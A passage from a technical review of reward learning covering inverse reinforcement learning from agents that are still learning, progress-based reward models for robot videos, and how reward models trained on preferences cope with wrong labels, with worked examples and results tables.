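$$\min_{\omega}\sum_t\left\lVert(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)-\alpha_t\,\nabla\psi_t\,\omega\right\rVert^2$$

The difference in brackets is the step the learner took, $\alpha_t$ is its learning rate, and $\psi_t$ contains the expected discounted total of each feature. The product $\nabla\psi_t\,\omega$ is the gradient the learner would have followed if $\omega$ were its true reward weights. An outside observer cannot see the policy's parameters or the learning rates, so LOGEL clones a policy from the trajectories at each stage of training, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and estimating the reward.

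The main baseline for LOGEL was Jacq and colleagues' 2019 method, which assumes that every update improves the policy. In a small grid world with four types of learner, LOGEL recovered the reward even from learners that do not follow the gradient directly. The 2019 method failed with one type of learner and needed more training steps than LOGEL with two others.

Ramponi and colleagues then used both methods to infer rewards from a PPO learner on two simulated robots. LOGEL found a useful reward on both, while the older method failed on Hopper. But LOGEL had a considerable advantage because its only features were the distance moved and the size of the action, which are close to what the task rewards, while the older method had to train a neural network. The researchers skipped the first ten training steps, which were too noisy, so LOGEL also has trouble with the early part of training.

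*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network for the reward, which removes the need for hand-chosen features. To clone a changing policy from little data, the method bundles several consecutive trajectories and treats them as coming from one policy. A larger bundle reduces random error but mixes policies that differ more. The method assumes a known, small learning rate, so that neighboring policies are nearly alike. Small steps also make overshooting less likely, so this assumption largely excludes one of the main ways a learner gets worse.

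*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested how accurate the observer's model of the learner has to be, using a grid world with 25 possible rewards. Before seeing any behavior, the observer gave each reward a probability of 4%. The simulated learners kept estimates of how good each action was and updated them after every trajectory. When the observer assumed that the learner already knew the environment and never changed, the probability it gave the true reward barely rose above 4%, even after 181 trajectories.

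Giles and Chan then gave the observer the right kind of learning model but the wrong value for one setting, $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, a learner relies on the rewards it received, and at $\lambda=0$, it relies on its own estimate of what comes next. For a learner with $\lambda=0.5$, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% whenever it assumed a $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.8. Only the worst mismatches produced results as bad as ignoring learning altogether.

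A roughly right learning model is therefore often good enough, at least in this small test. But a probability of 20% is still far from certainty, and the observer assumed the right family of learning rules with a wrong setting, whereas people may learn by rules outside that family.

Giles and Chan also describe a case in which a learner reveals its preferences even though its performance cannot improve. Two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner who does not know it might press the left button and receive an apple. Pressing left again would suggest that the learner likes apples, while switching to the right button would suggest the opposite. If this learner's trajectories were ranked by time, any difference in reward between earlier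 and later ones would be due to chance.

### Progress in robot videos

Recent reward models for robots have the same problem within a single trajectory. They order the frames of a video by elapsed time, on the assumption that the robot is closer to finishing its task in later frames. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption explicitly. Its method applies the pairwise logistic loss to frames of successful demonstrations and labels the later frame of each pair as better.

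*ReWiND*, a system by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), uses regression instead. For frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames, the model's target is $t/T$, a straight line from 0 to 1. If the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, the target is 0 throughout. A model trained only on successful videos might learn that progress always rises, so the researchers also create failures by playing part of a video backward. They cut it at a random frame $i$ and append the preceding frames in reverse order, with targets of

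$$\frac{i-1}{T},\ \frac{i-2}{T},\ \ldots,\ \frac{i-k}{T}$$

If a 100-frame video is cut at frame 60 and then rewound by 20 frames, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. If the robot had just grasped a cup before the cut, the rewound clip looks as though the robot let go of it.

The researchers tested how well the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 unfamiliar simulated tasks. The rank correlation was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. Rewinding allows the targets to fall as well as rise, because they depend on what the clip shows rather than how long it has lasted. But it can only return the robot to situations from the original video, so it would miss failures such as a real cup tipping over or rolling off the table, which might happen in practice.

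Real failures are harder to use, because nobody knows how much progress remains after the robot drops something. *ViVa* (2026) gives failed episodes a fixed penalty. Its target is the remaining share of the episode, plus the penalty if the episode fails, so it falls from about 1 to 0 in a success and from about 2 to 1 in a failure. Lower values are better. The penalty separates failures from successes at every moment, but within a failed episode the target still improves steadily, even while the robot is undoing its own work.

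Liang and colleagues avoid the problem in Robometer by giving unlabeled failures no progress targets and using them only in comparisons. The model learns to recognize falling progress by training on rewound videos. In one test video, its progress estimate dropped sharply when the robot dropped a marker. But a comparison between whole trajectories doesn't show where the worse one went wrong.

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, label the setbacks themselves. Annotators mark where a robot stalls, loses progress or recovers, without estimating how much progress it has made. If the robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the model learns that every marked frame during the setback should score below both the moment before the drop and the moment after the recovery. The loss for such a frame is

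$$\left[\,p_t-\min(p_{\text{before}},\,p_{\text{after}})+m\,\right]_+^2$$

where $p$ is predicted progress, $m$ is a margin and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative values into 0. Suppose the model predicts 0.50 before the drop and 0.55 after the recovery, and the margin is 0.10. Any prediction up to 0.40 during the setback costs nothing, and a prediction of 0.45 costs 0.0025. Successful videos without setbacks still have targets that rise with time, which fix the overall scale.

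These local orderings matter because the robot's extra reward at each step is essentially the change in predicted progress. A model that predicts rising progress during a drop rewards the robot for dropping the cup. Nie and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks with different versions of the reward model and measured the average success rate over the course of training:

| Training signal | Average success rate during training |
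|---|---|
| Time targets only | 19.6% |
| Time targets and comparisons of whole trajectories | 19.4% |
| Time targets and local orderings | 36.7% |

A version with the same mixture of data but without the loss for local orderings reached only 19.1%, so the extra data alone cannot explain the gain. Comparing whole trajectories did not help here, although it had helped Robometer rank attempts by quality.

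The model trained only on local orderings did worse on all four tasks than the model trained on both local orderings and time targets. It satisfied 59% of the orderings in a set of real setbacks, more than any other version, but its predictions varied by only 0.002 within a trajectory on average, so the extra reward was almost zero. The combined model was the best version for policy training, and its predictions varied by 0.51, but it satisfied only 54% of the setback orderings. The model trained only on time targets satisfied 42%.

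When Nie and colleagues adapted the model to real robots, marking the setbacks in five flawed trajectories took only about one minute per task. After 30 minutes of training on three insertion tasks, policies trained with the adapted model succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% for those trained with Robometer. The two models also differ in their underlying network and training data, so the simulated comparison is better evidence that the labels help.

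Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, assign numbers to setbacks. They collected 3,156 robot episodes, 263 of them with marked mistakes. During a mistake, the target progress value falls, at most as fast as it had been rising. Afterward, it climbs more steeply to reach the end of the current stage on schedule. For example, if the target is at 0.40 and has been rising by 0.01 per frame, a 20-frame mistake can lower it to 0.20.

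This rule makes the size of a setback depend on how long the mistake lasts. At 30 frames per second, a cup that falls in a tenth of a second lowers the target by only 0.03, however much work the fall undoes. Wang and colleagues describe the targets as a proxy. All of their episodes end in success, so the data contain recoveries but no lasting failures.

In a task with medicine bottles, 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes. The newer model's average error was 0.033, against 0.035 for an earlier model, SARM, but SARM had the higher rank correlation with the targets. Both models trained on the falling targets, so the comparison does not show how much those targets help. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, calls this literature fragmented, with some models predicting success from one image and others estimating progress or comparing trajectories.

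Researchers often test a progress model by measuring how well its predictions correlate with time. This makes sense for flawless demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues point out that it penalizes a model for correctly predicting a drop. If the four checkpoints are four moments in a video, perfect predictions of 10, 30, 20 and 50 have a rank correlation of 0.8 with time. A model that misses the drop and predicts 11, 22, 33 and 44 scores 1. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the order of the predictions with the order of the annotated targets.

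## What happens when labels are wrong

A bad index produces labels that agree with each other, so the error doesn't show up in the data. Scattered mistakes are easier to tolerate because correct comparisons contradict them. Their damage depends on how strongly each wrong label influences the reward model and on which pairs are mislabeled.

### The pull of one wrong label

Suppose the reward model correctly predicts that A's return is 2 higher than B's, but the label has B as the winner. If $d$ is the predicted gap, the model's probability that A wins is $p=1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is 0.88 here. A positive slope of the loss with respect to $d$ makes training narrow the gap, so the slope measures how strongly the label pushes the model toward the error.

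With a hard label, the loss is $-\log(1-p)$. The slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p=0.88$$

If the designer smooths the label to 0.8, the target for A is 0.2 instead of 0. The slope of a soft-label loss is the predicted probability minus the target, which here is 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68.

The label-flip model allows for a flip with probability $\varepsilon$, so its loss is $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)+\varepsilon p]$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the slope is

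$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p(1-p)}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)+\varepsilon p}=\frac{0.6\times0.105}{0.272}=0.23$$

This matches the expectation-maximization example with the same numbers, where the suspect label counted as a soft label of 0.65 for the other trajectory, giving 0.88 − 0.65 = 0.23.

The losses differ more as the model becomes more confident:

| Pull toward the wrong label | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
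|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothed to 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Flip model, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Label smoothing subtracts 0.2 from a label's pull on the reward model, whatever the gap between the two predicted rewards, so a label that contradicts the reward model still pulls harder as the reward model grows more confident. Under the flip model, which assumes that some labels are reversed, that pull fades at high confidence. This helps only if the reward model's prediction is right, because a correct label that contradicts a confident mistake loses its pull in the same way.

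A correct hard label on this pair would widen the gap with a strength of only 0.12, so one wrong label cancels about seven right ones. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, derive this ratio for any gap $d$. It simplifies to $e^d$, which is 7.4 at a gap of 2 and 55 at a gap of 4. The imbalance limits how far the gap can grow but does not reverse the order. If 80% of the labels on a free pair are right, the gap settles at 1.39.

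A designer who knows the flip rate can also subtract the expected effect of the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for training language models directly on preferences, and it works for reward models too:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{recorded winner})-\varepsilon\,\ell(\text{recorded loser})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\ell(X)$ is the pairwise logistic loss for a label that names X. The correction raises the pull of a wrong label from 0.88 to 1.21 and the push of a correct label from 0.12 to 0.45. With 80% correct labels, the average push is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.21 = 0.12, the same as with error-free labels. The correction is therefore right on average, but it gives each label more influence, so chance matters more in small datasets.

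The *Guide* gives an expected flip rate of 5% to 20% for most annotation. The crowd labels that Brown and colleagues collected for T-REX were wrong between 12% and 41% of the time, depending on the game.

### When the label is a return

With squared error, a label's pull on the prediction grows in proportion to the error, without limit. Suppose ten trajectories are so alike that the network predicts the same return for all of them. Each earned 100, but someone recorded one as 1,000. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean of the recorded returns, 190. At a prediction of 100, the bad label pulls as hard as 90 labels that are each off by 10. The pull of a hard label on a single comparison never exceeds 1, so one wrong comparison cannot have this effect.

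The Huber loss limits the damage. For an error $e$ and a threshold $\delta$, it is

$$H(e)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^2 & \text{if } |e|\le\delta\\[2pt] \delta\left(|e|-\tfrac12\delta\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so its slope never exceeds $\delta$. With a threshold of 50, the best prediction for the ten trajectories is 105.6. The drawback is that a trajectory with a truly exceptional return loses influence too.

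SSRR is less vulnerable to this problem than ordinary regression because fitting its curve averages out much of the error in the proxy returns. Chen and colleagues fit the curve by least squares, but a Huber loss could make the fit more robust.

Small labeling mistakes matter less with squared error. Recording a return of 100 as 101 has almost no effect, whereas a label that reverses two nearly equal trajectories produces a gradient of about 0.5, however small the true difference.

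In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) tested regression on wrong returns. They studied tasks in which the reward depends on earlier events. For example, a treasure might count only after the agent has picked up a key. They trained reward models to predict each trajectory's total return, using squared error. To make some labels wrong, they swapped returns between trajectories, affecting up to half of the data. They repeated each test three times on four navigation tasks.

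Both return and reward predictions got worse as more labels were swapped, at a rate that varied by task. The best model, a network with memory, usually stayed ahead of the others. On all but one measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before it did as badly as a memoryless network trained on correct labels. In these tasks, whether the model could represent the reward therefore mattered more than moderate label noise.

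Swapping is a fairly gentle corruption because every wrong label is still a return that some trajectory earned. If a share $s$ of the labels ends up on random trajectories, the average label for a trajectory with true return $G$ is

$$(1-s)\,G+s\,\bar G$$

where $\bar G$ is the mean return. Swapping half the labels thus halves the gaps between trajectories but keeps their order, given enough data. Early and colleagues did not test pairwise losses, and they did not train policies on the rewards learned from swapped labels.

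### Random flips, close calls and shared mistakes

Random flips affect easy and hard comparisons alike. More data helps because correct labels outnumber wrong ones on every kind of pair. Flips also shrink gaps, but the flip model and the corrected loss can undo this.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar test with graded labels for language-model responses. With 25% of the training labels replaced by random ones, accuracy on RewardBench was 0.804, close to the result without noise. With 50% replaced, it was 0.757. A random label is still right about which response is better roughly half the time, so only about half of the replacements reverse a preference. The test used only one training method, so it does not compare losses.

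Judges also make mistakes when two trajectories are close in quality. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for such mistakes, so the ordinary pairwise loss suits them. Soft labels near 0.5 also work well, and dropping close pairs, as D-REX does on robot tasks, removes many errors. Aouad and colleagues used noisy labels of this kind in their experiment. They kept the initial network and the sequence of comparisons fixed, so only the labeling errors can explain the slightly looser fit.

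*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* shows how mild these errors can be. A small vision-language model compared images from a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart and got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong. The agent still learned, reaching a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, so the learned reward was still right about the clear cases. On a harder task, in which a robot arm moves a ball into a goal, the same model got 46.3% of comparisons wrong and the agent failed.

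The study also tested RIME, the method that filters and reverses suspicious labels, with nine kinds of simulated error. The table gives average returns over five runs for four of these error types, with 30% of the labels wrong.

| Task | Random pairs | Similar trajectories | Pairs the reward model rates as close | Similar and rated as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 517 | 498 | 369 |
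| HalfCheetah | 473 | 381 | 182 | 295 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 214 | 195 | 156 |

Errors on close pairs did less harm than random flips on Walker but more on the other two tasks, although results varied widely between runs. One reason may be that the pairs in the fourth column are close only according to the current reward model, which is still inaccurate early in training. The simulated judge also mislabeled every one of these pairs. A person who cannot tell two trajectories apart would be right about half the time, so these labels are much more misleading than ordinary uncertainty would make them.

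The paper emphasizes that methods without an error filter often beat RIME. Across the noise settings tested, RIME was the best of four methods in 6% of the HalfCheetah cases, 37% of the Walker cases and 44% of the Quadruped cases. Each method would win 25% of the time by chance, so the evidence against filtering is strong only on HalfCheetah.

Systematic bias is the hardest error to correct. Suppose judges always prefer a robot with long strides, even when it falls over. If this preference leads them to choose the wrong robot in 10% of the comparisons, the error rate is 10%, but every label on those pairs is wrong. A reward model can fit these labels by rewarding long strides, and the flip model will then treat them as correct. Asking more judges with the same preference does not help, and a soft label based on their votes would show complete agreement.

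Correcting a bias requires information from outside the biased labels, such as a few trusted comparisons or a measured outcome. If only a minority of judges share the bias and they can be identified from the data, methods like the trust-or-flip model of Hosseini and colleagues can reduce their influence. That model uses a single trust value per person, so it is better suited to judges who are wrong about everything than to judges with one specific bias.

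### A loss that lets go of wrong labels

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose Soft-TAC, a loss whose pull fades when the model confidently disagrees with a label. Their starting point is a score equal to the share of comparisons a reward gets right minus the share it gets wrong. That score changes in jumps, so they smooth it with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1:

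$$L=1-y\tanh(\alpha d)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the label names A and −1 if it names B, and $\alpha$ sets how abrupt the transition is. With $\alpha=1$ and a gap of 2, the pull of a wrong label and the push of a correct one are equal, at 0.07, so a wrong label cancels one correct label on the same pair instead of seven.

This symmetry makes random flips harmless on average. If A is truly better and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the expected loss is

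$$(1-2\varepsilon)\left[1-\tanh(\alpha d)\right]+2\varepsilon$$

The flips rescale the original loss and add a constant, so the same reward minimizes the loss with or without them, as long as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on classification with noisy labels.

Muslimani and colleagues prove a similar result for error rates that differ from pair to pair. Their theorem requires the rate to stay below one half on every pair, so it does not cover the judges who always favor long strides. It also requires a reward that fits all the correct labels, and it holds only as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. In that limit the loss counts wrongly ordered pairs and provides no gradient, so the experiments used $\alpha=1$.

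A toy test of Soft-TAC uses five items with feature values 0 to 4 and one unknown weight $w$, so an item's reward is $w$ times its value. Four comparisons correctly favor the higher of two neighboring items, and a fifth wrongly favors item 2 over item 4. After 40 passes through the data, Soft-TAC had raised the weight to about 2.3, and the wrong comparison had almost no effect. With the ordinary pairwise logistic loss, the wrong comparison still produced an opposing gradient of about 1.5, and the weight rose only slightly.

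However, any positive weight puts all five items in the right order. The logistic loss reaches its minimum at a weight of 0.53, where the four correct comparisons, each pushing at 0.37, balance the wrong one. The error shrinks the reward without reversing it. Calculating the best weight for other losses on the same five comparisons gives a direct comparison:

| Loss | Best weight |
|---|---|
| Labels smoothed to 0.8 | 0.31 |
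| Hard labels | 0.53 |
| Loss corrected for a flip rate of 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Flip model with a flip rate of 0.2 | grows without limit |
| Soft-TAC | grows without limit |

All five losses recover the correct order. Label smoothing shrinks the reward even more than hard labels do, while the flip model and Soft-TAC give the mislabeled comparison less and less influence. With those two losses, the weights keep growing until training ends, so the data do not determine the scale of the reward.

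In their main experiments, Muslimani and colleagues used the same comparisons and the same type of reward model for both losses, with training settings tuned separately for each. The results on the three standard tasks were modest:

| Task | Human labels | Soft-TAC | Pairwise logistic loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 148 comparisons by one person | 70% | 50% | 0.29 |
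| Reacher, return | Ratings by seven people | −23.3 | −30.6 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, return | Ratings by six people | 1,011 | 991 | 0.40 |

Muslimani and colleagues converted ratings from the R4 study into pairs. Soft-TAC had the higher average on each task, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The clearest success was in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers learned only the weight for progress along the track and kept the rest of the reward fixed. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and an average lap time of 270.7 seconds, while the logistic loss produced a weight of 0.5 and an average of 277.7 seconds. All six Soft-TAC runs were faster than all six runs with the logistic loss. Shrinking the learned weight matters here because progress then counts for less relative to the fixed parts of the reward.

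The 1,429 labels in this experiment came from measured lap times, so they contained no human errors. A reward with a single adjustable weight could not fit the conflicting comparisons. The experiment shows that Soft-TAC can set aside labels that do not fit the model, which is helpful when the labels are wrong but risky when the model is too simple. A correct label can also lose its influence if the model confidently disagrees with it. At a gap of 4 in the wrong direction, that influence is only 0.001.

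### Breaking up the pairs

Another approach is to turn each comparison into two labels, "won" and "lost". Sun, Shen and Ton compared this approach with the Bradley-Terry loss in over 12,000 runs in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the conference version of their 2024 paper. They used six language models, two datasets and a large reward model as the judge. To test the effect of errors, they trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons at six noise levels, with between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses.

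When fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, the model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss selected better responses than the classifiers did. At higher error rates, the quality of the classifiers' selections fell less, and they selected the better responses. One classifier used the same type of network as the Bradley-Terry model, so comparing those two isolates the effect of the training objective. The other used decision trees, so its results also reflect a change of architecture.

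Sun and colleagues made errors more likely on close pairs, with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta r}}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in quality and a smaller $\beta$ means a less reliable judge. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward multiplied by $\beta$. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore assumed the right kind of error at every noise level, and it still lost to the classifier when errors were common. One explanation could be that the classifier needs less data to learn a usable ranking. The experiment doesn't show how either method copes with random flips on easy pairs, and it tests one-off choices rather than trajectories.

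Sun and colleagues also reduced labeling errors by comparing responses to different prompts. Such responses tend to differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt. This improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar.

Muslimani and colleagues object that splitting a pair discards information about what each trajectory was compared with. A good trajectory that narrowly lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a terrible trajectory. This adds noise even when every comparison is correct, which might explain why the classifiers did worse with accurate labels.

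Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA, also discards the pairings. It puts the winners in one set and the losers in another, then trains a network to summarize each set as a list of numbers. A contrastive loss makes summaries of random halves of the same set similar and summaries of different sets dissimilar. The reward for a new trajectory is its similarity to the summary of all the winners. If most winners really are good, a few bad ones should have little effect on what the winners have in common.

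The researchers flipped up to 40% of the labels in datasets of 100 to 500 comparisons and trained policies from fixed recordings. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, which uses the pairwise logistic loss, with a version of Preference Transformer that drops the worst-fitting labels, and with DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model. The table shows each method's normalized return, averaged over six datasets with eight runs each.

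| Flipped labels | Preference Transformer | Dropping worst-fitting labels | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

SARA's performance held steady when up to 20% of labels were wrong, and its average was the highest at every error rate. Its lead over each competitor was statistically significant across the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate, though the test treats results from the same dataset as independent.

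A policy's return is a weak measure of reward quality in these tests because the recordings limit what the policy can do. On one walking-robot dataset, Preference Transformer's reward had a correlation of −0.14 with the true reward when 40% of the labels were wrong, yet its policy scored 93.7, compared with 107.6 for the true reward. On one kitchen task, SARA scored 64.8 with clean labels, while the true reward scored 44.9.

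These methods also differ in more than their losses. In a closer comparison, Rajaram and colleagues kept the encoder the same size but applied the contrastive loss to single trajectories, then trained a Bradley-Terry reward on the result. Across four datasets, this version averaged 80.4, 79.4 and 78.2 at 10%, 20% and 40% label errors, while SARA averaged 88.9, 88.2 and 81.6. SARA was better at every error rate, but its score fell more as errors increased. There was no test on clean labels, so SARA's lead could reflect a better representation as much as resistance to errors.

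### No direct test of all four targets

No published experiment appears to compare hard labels, soft labels, regression targets and latent labels under the same corruption. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) comes closest. It trained the same type of network on simulated ratings from 1 to 10, using squared error, and on hard comparisons, using the pairwise logistic loss. Both types of feedback covered 10,000 short segments of behavior. It added noise of comparable size to each, which reversed comparisons mainly between segments of similar quality.

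On HalfCheetah and a two-legged walker, rewards learned from ratings and from comparisons both correlated considerably less with the true reward as noise increased, and neither type of label was clearly more robust. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the trained policies, perhaps because it acted like label smoothing. But the experiment did not include soft labels or a flip model, and a ten-point rating contains more information than a comparison.

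A fair test would also need a common definition of corruption. If half of the trajectories have their returns shuffled at random, about 29% of all pairs end up in the wrong order, and the errors cluster around the shuffled trajectories. Flipping 29% of the pairs at random produces the same error rate, but the errors are spread evenly and are easier to average out. Researchers could corrupt the returns once and derive every type of label from the same corrupted values. They could then repeat the test with errors made by human judges.
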